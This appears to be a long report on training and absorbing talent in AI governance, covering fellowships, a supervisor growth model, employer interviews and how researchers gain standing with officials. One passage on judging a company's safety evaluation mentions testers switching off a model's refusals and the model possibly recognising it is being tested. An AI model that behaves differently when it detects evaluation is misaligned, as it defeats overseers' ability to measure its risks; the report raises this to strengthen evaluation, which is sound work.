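There is no good reason to expect learning to be strictly proportional to time spent in training. Trainees may learn the most in their first weeks, or they may need a year before anything they learn lasts. The only twelve trainees who left within a year had careers similar to those of non-attendees, but that is too few people to settle the question. The trainees who stayed longest may also have been the most promising to begin with, which would make the extra year look more beneficial than it was.

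Many non-attendees received research training elsewhere, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall, so the study mostly measures the benefit of training at the NIH over training at another institution. The estimated effect on publications was smaller for applicants from 1973 to 1975, which the researchers think was probably because good training had become available in more places. Likewise, a GovAI fellowship adds less to someone's career if they would otherwise have joined another good programme than if they would have returned to an unrelated job.

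The NIH program resembled GovAI's in some ways. It let trainees work on problems they chose and taught them basic science in evening courses, much as GovAI combines an independent project with seminars. Many of the physicians were also new to research, as Nadia is. For people like her, shortening the program may weaken its effect on career choice less than its effect on skill, because three months is long enough to discover that they enjoy research. A political scientist with a doctorate has already done research, and so has less to learn about whether they enjoy it.

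A modest gain in skill from three months of research seems plausible, but we can't reliably estimate its size from the medical studies. Those studies also measured success mainly by papers, grants and research jobs. A governance fellow who joins a ministry and never publishes again would count as a failure on most of those measures, even if the fellowship made her much better at advising ministers.

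### What research does not teach about government

Employers interviewed by MATS named government experience as the main skills gap in governance. A fellowship at a research institute does little to fill it. A fellow studying export controls can read the law and interview officials, but she may choose her own question and have three months to answer it. A minister may give an official two days to answer a question, and the official must first clear the text with two departments that disagree.

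Much of what the official knows is tacit in Polanyi's sense. He can tell which objection from the finance ministry is serious and which is routine, and he knows that a proposal sent after the budget closes will wait a year. He may not think to mention any of this in an interview, just as the laser builders left out details they hadn't realised were important. A supervisor who has never worked in government is a middle man on these questions, with only second-hand knowledge to pass on.

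GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offers a partial remedy. The programme focuses on how the American political system shapes AI governance, and GovAI may arrange part-time fellowships for government staff and think-tank researchers already working in Washington. A fellow who spends half the week in a Senate office could quickly tell Nadia that nobody there will read her 40-page report, though she would still be learning about the office secondhand.

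A placement inside government would let a junior researcher see directly how government works. In Collins's study, four of the twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser involved someone moving for a long period, and a placement is the nearest equivalent. It should be better than research for learning the procedures, deadlines and habits of a particular institution. This knowledge matters after a paper is finished because findings can go unused. In DellaVigna and colleagues' study, American cities left most of their trial results unused.

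Placements have their own weaknesses as training. A short-term intern may spend months taking notes at meetings, and confidentiality rules can prevent her from showing her best work to outsiders. Busy officials have little time to explain why they rejected a draft. An intern might learn how a department approves a testing requirement but not whether the test works. A lawyer who has already worked in a trade ministry would probably gain more from a research fellowship, and a recent doctoral graduate more from a placement.

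### When AI tools do the junior work

An AI system can now produce a literature review, write the code for a statistical model and draft a paper in less time than a fellow needs to read the main sources. Junior researchers used to do this work themselves and learned from it. If Nadia had asked an AI system to summarize the evidence on smuggling, she might have received the four matching estimates in one paragraph and never traced them to a single official.

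The laser study gives a reason to be cautious about using AI to replace colleagues as well as tasks. A language model learns largely from what people have written, and the British laboratories failed when they had only written sources. The analogy is imperfect, though, because much governance research consists of written arguments. An AI system can point out a gap in an argument at any hour, while a supervisor may be available only once a week. A fellow who writes her own draft and then asks an AI system for objections may get more practice at answering criticism than earlier fellows did.

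How AI tools affect a fellow's learning probably depends on what she does with the time they save. If they cut coding and drafting from four weeks of a ten-week project to one, she could spend the other three interviewing customs officials or working on a second question, and practise more of the skills that are hard to learn from documents. She could also spend those weeks producing a longer paper that she doesn't fully understand. Supervisors may struggle to tell from the text alone whether she understands it, so they have more reason to ask fellows to defend their work aloud.

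It is less clear whether people can learn to judge drafts without having written many. If they can, programmes could drop much of the apprentice work without harm. If they can't, a field that gives this work to AI systems would produce more papers now but have fewer competent supervisors in ten years.

Fellowships could test this directly by randomly asking half their fellows to do the first literature review and draft without AI tools. At the end, everyone would do the same task unaided, and graders would mark it without knowing who was in which group. With 100 fellows, such a trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations, which is large for a change in teaching method. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.32 would take 300 fellows, so several programmes would have to run the trial together to get an answer within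 a year or two.

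## How many newcomers the field can take in

Nadia, the trade lawyer, needs a supervisor who has time to teach her. After the fellowship she also needs an employer with a vacancy, the money to pay her and somebody to check her work. Absorptive capacity can mean a field's ability to take in and develop people like her. The phrase also has an older meaning in management research, an organisation's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge. Dafoe uses it both ways in consecutive paragraphs, first for junior talent and then for a country's capacity to use cutting-edge science.

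### Why an organisation has to know something already

The older meaning comes from *Absorptive Capacity*, in which the innovation economists Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal.

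A firm that does its own research therefore gets the findings and becomes better at understanding other people's research. This could explain why some companies pay for basic research that their competitors can read for free. Firms can also build the necessary knowledge through manufacturing or advanced training. Hiring consultants or new staff works less well, because outsiders don't know the firm's needs and routines, and much of that knowledge is tacit.

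Cohen and Levinthal could not measure absorptive capacity directly, so they tested one of its consequences. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. The economists combined a survey of research managers with 1970s spending data on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing. The managers rated the relevance of eleven sciences to their industry on a seven-point scale.

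Firms find basic sciences such as physics harder to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because physicists rarely have a firm's problems in mind. In one estimate, each extra point of relevance was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19 per cent of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.08 per cent for an applied one. Computer science looked more like a basic science, perhaps because it was changing so fast that firms needed more staff to keep up.

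The pattern fits the theory, but it shows how much firms spent and gives little evidence about whether they learned anything. The idea still caught on, and *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts more than 10,000 publications that cited it in its first 20 years.

### A government with a safety evaluation to judge

Suppose an AI company sends a ministry an evaluation concluding that its new model can't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. An official who has never run such a test can check that the report is complete and that the conclusion follows from the results. An official who has run one would also ask whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals, how long they had spent looking for better prompts, and whether the model had shown signs of recognising that it was being tested. Any of these answers could overturn the conclusion,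 and the company may not have thought to include them.

The ministry could pay a consultancy to review the evaluation, but then it would have to judge the consultancy's report. A single in-house expert would not be enough either. Cohen and Levinthal point out that the colleagues of such a "gatekeeper" need some background of their own to use what the gatekeeper tells them. A lone evaluator in a department of lawyers might have well-founded doubts about the test, but nobody would know how to turn those doubts into a condition of approval.

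This is a good argument for governments to run some evaluations themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. A small country might only repeat a few of a company's tests, or send two officials to work at a larger institute for a year. But a ministry that waits could suffer something like what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer tell which developments matter and finds it increasingly expensive to catch up.

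Officials who can't judge technical evidence may also write bad rules. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research and talent that AI governance needs, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements might burden research and favour large, established companies without making products safe.

Ministries will need to recruit many of these officials, so how well they can use outside knowledge depends partly on how many capable people the field can train.

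### A simple growth model

Dafoe does not explain what limits the number of juniors a field can develop. A field presumably needs supervisors to teach them, managers to run the organisations, posts for them to move into, and money. The number of supervisors is the easiest of these limits to model.

Let S be the number of people able to supervise. Each of them supervises m juniors. Every year a fraction p of the juniors become able to supervise, and a fraction d of the seniors leave. Then:

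S next year = S × (1 + pm − d)

The group of seniors therefore grows at a rate of pm − d. Nobody has measured p or d for AI governance, so the numbers here are illustrative. If 100 seniors supervise three juniors each, and p and d are both 0.10, then 30 of the 300 juniors become able to supervise within a year, while ten seniors leave. The field then has 120 seniors, an increase of 20 per cent.

A funder in a hurry might ask each senior to supervise five juniors. If they get so much less attention that p falls by half, the field trains more people but produces fewer supervisors:

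| | Three juniors each | Five juniors each |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors at the start | 300 | 500 |
| Share who become able to supervise each year | 10% | 5% |
| New supervisors in the first year | 30 | 25 |
| Seniors who leave in the first year | 10 | 10 |
| Annual growth in supervisors | 20% | 15% |
| Room for newcomers after one year | 90 | 100 |
| Supervisors after ten years | 619 | 405 |

The room for newcomers is the number of places supervisors can offer minus the number of juniors still in training. With three juniors each, 120 supervisors have 360 places. If none of the original juniors has left, 270 still need a place, which leaves room for 90 newcomers. The field with larger groups has room for 100, on top of the 200 extra people it took at the start, so it looks more successful for a while, but from the fourth year onwards it takes in fewer newcomers than the other field.

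The result depends on how much being in a larger group harms juniors. With five juniors per supervisor, growth would stay at 20 per cent if p fell from 0.10 to 0.06, so the larger groups are worth having if p falls by less than 40 per cent.

### Whether large groups train fewer supervisors

Some evidence on this comes from academic science. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) linked records of who trained whom to the publications of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. A trainee's group was everyone the same mentor had trained within five years of the trainee's graduation, and the study compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest. A trainee "survived" if they trained at least one person within 25 years.

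Among people who graduated in the 1990s, the survival rate was 30 to 40 per cent lower in big groups than in small ones. But the survivors from big groups tended to train more people and attract more citations.

Xing and colleagues present the lower survival rate as a warning about large groups. It is a warning for an individual student, but a field that needs supervisors should care about the total number produced. If survival is 40 per cent lower, a group only has to be about 1.7 times as large to produce the same number of new supervisors. Groups in the largest quarter were probably more than 1.7 times the size of those in the smallest. So the halving of p in the example may be too pessimistic, and a field might reasonably accept larger groups even though each junior would be better off in a small one.

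The comparison has weaknesses. Some "dropouts" may have taken excellent jobs in industry, and ambitious students may choose famous mentors with large groups. Large laboratories also have postdoctoral researchers who help train students, and a small policy institute may not have anyone in that role.

GovAI's ratio of fellows to researchers has risen, which is roughly the direction of change in the example. It had about 3.3 fellows in 2024 per researcher on staff at the start of 2025, and 4.4 to 4.8 fellows in 2025 per researcher on staff at the end of that year. The fellows weren't all there at once, and people outside the research team may have supervised some of them, so the higher ratio does not establish that each fellow got less attention. GovAI could show whether they did by publishing how many hours of supervision fellows received each year.

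### What employers told MATS

The main evidence that supervisors are scarce comes from 23 interviews MATS carried out in the last three months of 2025. John Teichman spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical AI safety, and MATS warns that its observations about governance come from a smaller sample. MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many interviewees held each view.

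Technical organisations described a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Even with enough money, a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its senior staff. Employers therefore hire very selectively. They want people who can set their own research agenda and contribute immediately, and they give the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. A few large organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal rules on headcount.

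This selectivity makes sense for each employer but can make the shortage worse. An organisation that spends two years training a newcomer may lose them to another that offers a better salary. If every organisation prefers to hire people trained elsewhere, they all compete for the same senior people without training any more of them. Philanthropic funders have a reason to pay for training because they benefit wherever the trainee ends up.

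Candidates for governance roles often lacked policy knowledge and government experience. Many who were technically strong did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what mechanisms regulators can use. Employers also wanted people who could explain technical issues to non-experts, build relationships with opponents and accept partial wins, which some good analysts apparently struggle to do. Research supervisors may not be able to teach these skills, so the field could have enough supervisors and still lack the right ones for governance.

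The interviewees thought AI was raising the standard that juniors have to meet. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with good judgement about what to work on. At the time, technical employers mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but most expected people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years.

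If they are right, p will fall, because juniors will need to learn more before they can supervise and may get less practice if AI tools do their early work. However, the examples are about code. An inexperienced policy analyst may be just as uncritical of a memo drafted by AI, but MATS gives no evidence on that.

MATS runs fellowships and ended the report by saying it was accepting donations, which is a reason to discount its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Its finding that supervisors are in short supply is more credible, because it is less convenient for an organisation that wants to train more juniors. Even so, a manager who has rejected 300 people may find it easier to blame a lack of supervisors than their own excessive caution. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition's predictions had held up, MATS had not formally checked but thought they were "directionally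 correct".

### Counting the newcomers

For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek spent part of spring 2026 reviewing the posts and documents she could find about hiring in the field, written over roughly the previous three years. She forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. She also identified 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, and her best guess is that the number of people who complete them each year is in the mid-hundreds.

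Żurek agrees that senior researchers who can supervise are hard to find, but her account draws heavily on the MATS interviews, so it adds little independent support. She acknowledges this, and that she had worked in the field for only four months. She was least certain about governance, where employers have published almost nothing recent about whom they need.

Going by her totals, supervising the fellowships seems feasible. If 2,250 fellows each meet a supervisor for an hour a week over twelve weeks, the meetings take 27,000 hours, which is the annual working time of about 16 people. Even if reading drafts triples that, fewer than 50 full-time supervisors could do all the work. In practice, hundreds of researchers each do a small share of it. Employers have a larger burden because they have to supervise a junior for years.

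It is less clear that there are enough jobs. McAleese estimates that about 500 people work in non-technical AI safety and that the field grows by about 30 per cent a year. That growth would add about 150 posts in a year, and another 50 would open if a tenth of the existing staff left. If governance programmes produced 500 graduates in the same year, there would be 2.5 graduates for every opening.

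Each of these figures could be badly wrong. Ordinary ministries and company policy teams also hire fellows, and some fellows are students, already have jobs, or go on to another fellowship. But the comparison is a reason to doubt that adding supervisors would be enough for the field to take in everyone it trains. Clay's estimate that about 80 per cent of former fellows still work in AI safety is only mildly reassuring, because most of them graduated when the programmes were smaller.

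### When posts run out first

A field can train more people than it can employ, as American engineering departments have done. In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) divided the number of new PhDs each year by the number of professors, then multiplied by 20, their estimate of a professor's career length in years. At the average rate from 2006 to 2021, a professor would train 8.1 PhDs over a career. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of them can take the professor's place, so a new PhD had about a 12 per cent chance of a tenure-track job.

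The shortage there was of posts, and extra supervisors would only have made the competition for them worse. The ratio ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, although universities classify environmental engineering inconsistently.

*Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* includes this limit in its model of the academic workforce, where openings come from professors who leave and from new posts that universities create. The growth model can include it too. Suppose that ten of the 100 seniors leave and funders pay for only five additional senior posts. The 30 juniors who have become able to supervise then compete for 15 openings. The number of working supervisors grows by 5 per cent instead of 20, and the other 15 juniors have to find work elsewhere.

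That may not be a waste. Most engineering PhDs never become professors, and many use their training in companies or government. Someone who has learned to judge safety evaluations and then joins a finance ministry leaves the field as McAleese counts it, but may do more good there than at another institute. The number of specialist posts in AI governance is therefore a poor measure of how many people can use the training.

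### Places that stay empty

Żurek also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few governance programmes. Programmes with unfilled places already have the supervisors and funding for more fellows, so neither limits their intake. She suggests that these governance programmes may struggle to find applicants who meet their basic requirements. Government jobs can require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and a programme that prepares people for them may have to reject applicants who lack these.

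Alternatively, the programmes may be too cautious. Take the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for 30 places, with a correlation of 0.4 between scores and later performance. If the programme admits only the top 25, their expected performance is 0.94 standard deviations above the average applicant's. For the next five, it is 0.77 above. Leaving those five places empty makes sense only if the programme's minimum standard falls within that narrow gap, or if a weak fellow does real harm. A programme that can't measure performance precisely is unlikely to know that its standard falls there.

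Technical programmes also turn away supervisors. MATS accepted everyone who applied to supervise in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of applicants for winter 2026. Some of those rejected may have been poor supervisors or wanted to work on topics that MATS considered unimportant. Still, a shortage of people willing to supervise can't be the whole problem if nearly three-quarters of applicants are rejected.

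Operations staff may be scarcer than supervisors. According to Żurek, advertisements for general operations jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Senior roles such as head of operations are especially hard to fill, because few candidates have both the experience and a commitment to the field. An institute without such a person may be unable to run recruitment, payroll and an office for ten more researchers, however many supervisors it has. Training has done little to help so far. The Generator Residency, a new programme for people in these roles, planned only 15 to 30 places for summer 2026.

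Grantmakers may be a bottleneck too. Żurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If they don't have time to read a proposal, the applicant can't create a post even when the money exists. This shortage may be easier to fix than the others, since Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. But insiders disagree about how much training a grantmaker needs. Hazell joined Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school, while 80,000 Hours describes grantmaking as work for people with experience of the field.

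The evidence that supervisors are in short supply is reasonably strong for technical research organisations. In governance it comes from only a handful of interviews, and a shortage of people with government experience seems at least as likely. Limits can also differ between organisations. For example, an institute may lack a head of operations while a ministry has spare supervisors but no permission to hire.

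### Data that would settle the dispute

Employers already have most of the information needed to tell these explanations apart. They know how long each vacancy stayed open, how many applicants met the standard, how many offers candidates declined, and why they rejected the people who came closest. If 30 governance employers gave these figures to a trusted outsider every six months, the outsider could publish totals without identifying anyone. Each kind of shortage should leave a different pattern:

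| What is scarce | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Supervisors | Senior research jobs stay open for months, and employers with money turn away juniors who meet the standard |
| Posts or money | Employers advertise few jobs, fill them quickly and reject many good candidates |
| Suitable newcomers | Fellowships and junior jobs go unfilled although supervisors have time |
| Operations staff | Operations jobs stay open longest, and employers postpone other hiring until they fill them |
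| Grantmakers | Good proposals wait months for a decision while funders leave part of their budgets unspent |

A long vacancy is ambiguous, because the employer may be offering too little money or looking for a combination of skills that no candidate has. Salary data would help distinguish these cases. If institutes badly need supervisors and have the funds, pay for senior researchers should rise faster than pay for juniors. Hiring patterns would also help. If an organisation takes on two or three juniors within a year of hiring a senior researcher, the lack of a supervisor was probably limiting its junior hiring.

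### Ways to take in more people

Research managers are the most direct remedy for a shortage of supervisors. They can help a fellow plan a project, notice when it is falling behind and comment on drafts, so that the supervisor can spend the weekly hour on the research itself. If this lets each supervisor take four juniors instead of three without loss of quality, and the research managers are not drawn from the seniors, growth in the model rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

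If ten of the 100 seniors become research managers instead, the remaining 90 supervise 360 juniors and growth is 26 per cent. The change raises growth as long as each remaining supervisor can take at least 3.4 juniors. Żurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, which widens the choice of candidates, but she also lists the role among those particularly hard to fill. Such managers, like the middlemen in Collins's laser study, also can't pass on know-how they don't have.

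For governance, placements look more promising. The employers who spoke to MATS recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, and considered this far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. Placements also bring in supervisors whom the field does not have to train, since an experienced official who knows little about AI can still show Nadia how a rule gets through a department. The official's time is limited too, so the field would need to offer something in return, such as a fellow who can explain a technical report.

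Employers disagreed about how programmes should assess people. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. The trials would help if employers are overlooking good people, but they would do much less to ease a shortage of supervisors, because a month leaves little time for training and each candidate still needs supervision. A standard written evaluation from every fellow's supervisor would take less work and could go to several employers at once.

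MATS has moved to three fellowships a year to expand its capacity, and its autumn 2026 cohort includes a track for founders and field-builders. The extra cohort will increase the number of trained researchers only if its supervisors are new or had time to spare. The new track addresses the shortage of people to run organisations, but its participants will also need experienced colleagues to learn from.

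Keeping experienced people gets less attention than recruiting new ones. In the growth model, cutting the share of seniors who leave each year from 10 to 5 per cent raises growth from 20 to 25 per cent without adding any fellows. A funder could reduce departures by replacing one-year grants with five-year ones, so that senior researchers don't have to look for a new job every year.

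## How research gives people standing with decision-makers

A researcher who stays in the field for ten years may become someone officials call before drafting a rule. Dafoe counts this among the assets that research creates, and writes of "bestowing intellectual authority and prestige" on people with "thoughtful perspectives" on long-term risks from AI. People can gain such authority whether or not their judgement is right.

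### Being right, being believed and having power

Suppose Nadia, the trade lawyer, warns a ministry that smugglers could easily defeat its planned tracking system for AI chips. She may be right and still get no answer, while a famous professor may persuade everyone in the room with a mistaken argument. The minister has the power to cancel the system even if he has misunderstood both of them.

Research makes Nadia more likely to be right and officials more likely to believe her. Few of them will check her sources, and most will go by where she works, what she has published and who else takes her seriously. Research gives her no power over the decision unless the ministry hires her or lets her write the draft.

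Authority does good only if the person who gains it gives better advice than the decision-maker would otherwise have followed. A minister deciding alone might choose the better of two policies 60 per cent of the time. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time helps if the minister listens, but one who is right half the time does harm, and does more as his reputation grows. General Groves did this kind of harm when he convinced American leaders that their nuclear monopoly would last. Dafoe therefore recommends building the credibility and influence of "competent experts", which leaves open how to identify them.

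### How recognition builds on itself

*Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's study of a biology laboratory in California, describes how scientists gain standing through a "cycle of credibility". A scientist turns money into equipment and data, data into arguments, arguments into articles, and articles into recognition, which helps win the next grant.

For Nadia the cycle might start with a paper on chip tracking. A think tank invites her to present it at a workshop, where an official mentions that the ministry hasn't decided who will inspect the chips. She writes her next paper on inspections, and a funder who heard about the workshop pays for it. More people read the second paper, partly because they know her name and partly because it answers a question the ministry had.

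Her work has therefore improved along with her reputation, and some of her new standing is deserved. But an equally able researcher who missed the workshop would not have known which question to answer. The sociologist Robert Merton described a related advantage in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), where he argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work.

A simple model shows how one of two equally good experts can end up with most of the invitations to advise officials. Nadia and Omar have each advised the ministry once. Officials then invite one of them to each of ten further meetings, and the chance that they pick Nadia equals her share of the invitations so far. Whoever gets the first of these invitations will have two out of three, and so a two-thirds chance of getting the next. In this model, known as Pólya's urn, every split of the ten meetings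 is equally likely, from ten for Nadia to ten for Omar. There is a 55 per cent chance that one of them gets at least eight, compared with 11 per cent if officials tossed a coin each time. Someone who later learned that Nadia had advised the ministry nine times and Omar three times would naturally think she was the better expert.

Institutions can benefit from the same cycle. GovAI reports that in 2025 its researchers answered a growing number of requests for expert input from AI companies writing safety policies and governments writing public policy. That November, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, spoke at an event in GovAI's London office.

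### When officials turn to experts

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, gives the standard account of when experts influence governments. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to authority on the knowledge a policy requires. The members of such a community share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim.

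Haas expected such communities to matter most when decision-makers are unsure how to handle a complex problem. He expected their influence to last where members gain posts inside governments and international bodies. Agreement among the experts should also help, since an official who hears conflicting answers can choose the one that suits him.

Long-term AI governance easily meets the first condition, and some of its researchers now work in government. It is less clear that the field's researchers agree with one another. The 17 experts McLean interviewed disagreed about the main threat, and people who share a fear of catastrophe may still want different laws. The field is probably closer to several overlapping communities than to the single one Haas defines.

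### The people who drafted the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) allowed nine months to write the code. It invited independent experts to apply to chair four working groups and turn comments from companies, academics and civil society into successive drafts.

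The European Commission named 13 chairs and vice-chairs on 30 September (Kroet, 2024, *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*). Zenner and Kutterer (2024) had argued in Euronews before the announcement that the appointees' expertise and vision would be crucial in guiding the rules.

The drafters had influence but little formal power. The AI Office and a board of member states had to judge whether the code was adequate. AI companies could attend separate workshops with the chairs, as well as the meetings for all registered participants. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the final text, published in July 2025, as voluntary. However, a company that does not follow it must prove in some other way that it meets the law, which may take more time and effort, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction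 to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The drafters' wording therefore affected what companies would have to do.

The Commission published short biographies of all 13, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces. The first three columns below summarise seven of these biographies, and the last gives a judgement of how much research contributed to each appointment.

| Drafter | Research | Other experience | Role of research in the appointment |
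|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Peukert | European copyright law, for more than 25 years | Chaired the European Copyright Society | Probably decisive |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning, the method behind modern AI | Turing Award; founded the Mila institute | Probably decisive, but mainly through his fame in computer science |
| Marta Ziosi | Algorithmic bias, then standards for the most advanced AI | Founded a nonprofit | Probably large |
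| Markus Anderljung | AI regulation and the governance of computing power | GovAI's deputy director; secondment to the UK Cabinet Office | Large, but hard to separate from his government work |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer of an international report on AI safety | Founded a policy nonprofit in Berlin | Moderate; he had already done similar drafting |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral research on AI at Cambridge | Advised the UK technology secretary; co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute | Probably smaller than that of his government work |
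| Marietje Schaake | Fellow at Stanford; wrote a book on technology companies | Member of the European Parliament for ten years | Probably smaller than that of her time in parliament |

The AI Office selected people for their expertise, independence and ability to do the job. Applicants could show expertise through publications, but also through professional experience, degrees, awards or research projects. They could show ability through experience moderating large discussions or combining many people's comments, which few researchers get from writing papers. The Commission also considered gender balance and geographical diversity.

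Two of the 13 were still doctoral students, so a long publication record was evidently not essential. At least five had served in a government, a parliament or a public agency. Research and government experience may each have helped someone like Anderljung get the other. In a 2020 essay, Dafoe thanked him for specific input, four years before the Commission appointed him.

The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid, and the final code came a little over nine months after their appointment. A professor or a researcher at a well-funded institute could presumably do this work while keeping a salary. A freelance expert would have found it harder, although one vice-chair, Alexander Zacherl, did work independently. Philanthropic funding can therefore help people gain standing by letting them accept unpaid public work, without influencing who is selected.

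Three members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs, and had no answer by the time Kroet wrote. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that they questioned the timing and the chairs' international expertise. The AI Office could still help show how the chairs were chosen by publishing the qualifications of unsuccessful applicants without their names. If applicants with equally good publications but no government experience were mostly rejected, research was not the deciding factor.

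A public appointment can also raise a person's value to companies. By November 2025, four months after the code appeared, GovAI listed Rajkumar as working on international policy at Anthropic, a company the AI Act covers. His job there shows why the AI Office's check for existing conflicts of interest could not address every concern about independence, though it is not evidence that his drafting was biased.

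### An appointment that leads to another

Privitera's earlier report was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Seventy-five experts wrote it with the support of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Bengio chaired it, and Nuria Oliver, a third member of the EU group, sat on its expert advisory panel. At least three of the 13 drafters had therefore already worked on the same document.

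The credibility cycle could explain this. The report gave all three practice at combining experts' views and made them known to the governments that would later consult them. But the AI Office might have appointed Bengio anyway. The experience probably made more difference to Privitera, who was much less famous. His biography doesn't mention any research that would explain how he became the report's lead writer.

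Claire Dennis came to the report through the ERA fellowship and GovAI. She wrote her ERA paper on the UN's role with collaborators from the Simon Institute and UN University, and later co-wrote another on international governance. ERA says she "led" the Safety Report at GovAI. That is hard to reconcile with Privitera's title, but it may refer to part of the work or a later edition. Her fellowship research was clearly relevant, but she also had a master's degree in public affairs from Princeton and had represented the university at a UN climate conference, so she might have reached a similar position without ERA.

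The UK's AI Security Institute has hired several people from the research programmes. GovAI reports that both fellows and Research Scholars went there in 2025, but doesn't name them or describe their research in its chapter on the programmes. ERA lists three alumni at the institute. One is Tom Reed, which is also the name of a Research Scholar who joined GovAI in 2025 and gave a talk on grading tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. If they are the same person, he may have gained his expertise in government and taken it to GovAI, whereas the usual account is that people take expertise from research into government.

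A job at the institute also does not by itself give someone standing. A junior evaluator can affect a decision by finding a dangerous flaw in a model, even if no minister has heard of her. She was probably hired because she could run the tests, and her earlier research matters mainly as training and evidence of skill. She will have standing when people outside her team start asking for her opinion.

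Christoph Winter, the director of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), already has some standing with decision-makers. LawAI reports that he advised the European AI Office on legal aspects of the code of practice in 2025 and testified before the European Parliament. His testimony dealt partly with "law-following AI", the idea of designing AI systems to obey the law, and the institute published a research article on that idea the same year. Research clearly supplied some of the advice here. LawAI doesn't explain why the AI Office chose him, and his position as director of a specialised institute may have mattered as much as any paper.

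### Other ways to get a hearing

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. They were invited mainly because they control the technology. Unlike governance researchers, they know about unreleased systems and can decide when to release them. Researchers have less information but usually have less money at stake, so a council that heard only from the companies would have trouble telling whether they were warning it or promoting their products.

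Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, briefed members of Congress the same month. His scientific achievements are a good reason to listen to him on how neural networks learn, but a weaker reason to follow his advice on legislation. LeCun has comparable achievements and is much less worried about AI, so their achievements don't show which of them is right.

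Money can get people a hearing even if they have no expertise. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes the AI industry's lobbying in 2025, which included advertising campaigns and political funds of $100 million. The backers of one network of these funds included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Standing gained through research can fade when others compete for attention. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that advanced AI had "freaked out" the congressman in him. A year later he co-chaired a House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on the most advanced systems, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. By then technology companies, including IBM and Meta, were campaigning against strict rules. But Lieu also explained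 that he wanted to know exactly what threat or harm a law would prevent before he legislated, and researchers could help with that. GovAI's later work on threat modelling, such as Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk, tries to answer that kind of question.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

Some people reach decision-makers through a placement before they have a reputation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, gives people with technical expertise about ten weeks of part-time training and helps them find a host, such as a Senate office, a federal department or a think tank. It then pays their salaries for a year or two. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

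In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* presented Horizon fellows as part of a campaign to put AI catastrophe at the top of the agenda. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests, and should not draft laws that might benefit its backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

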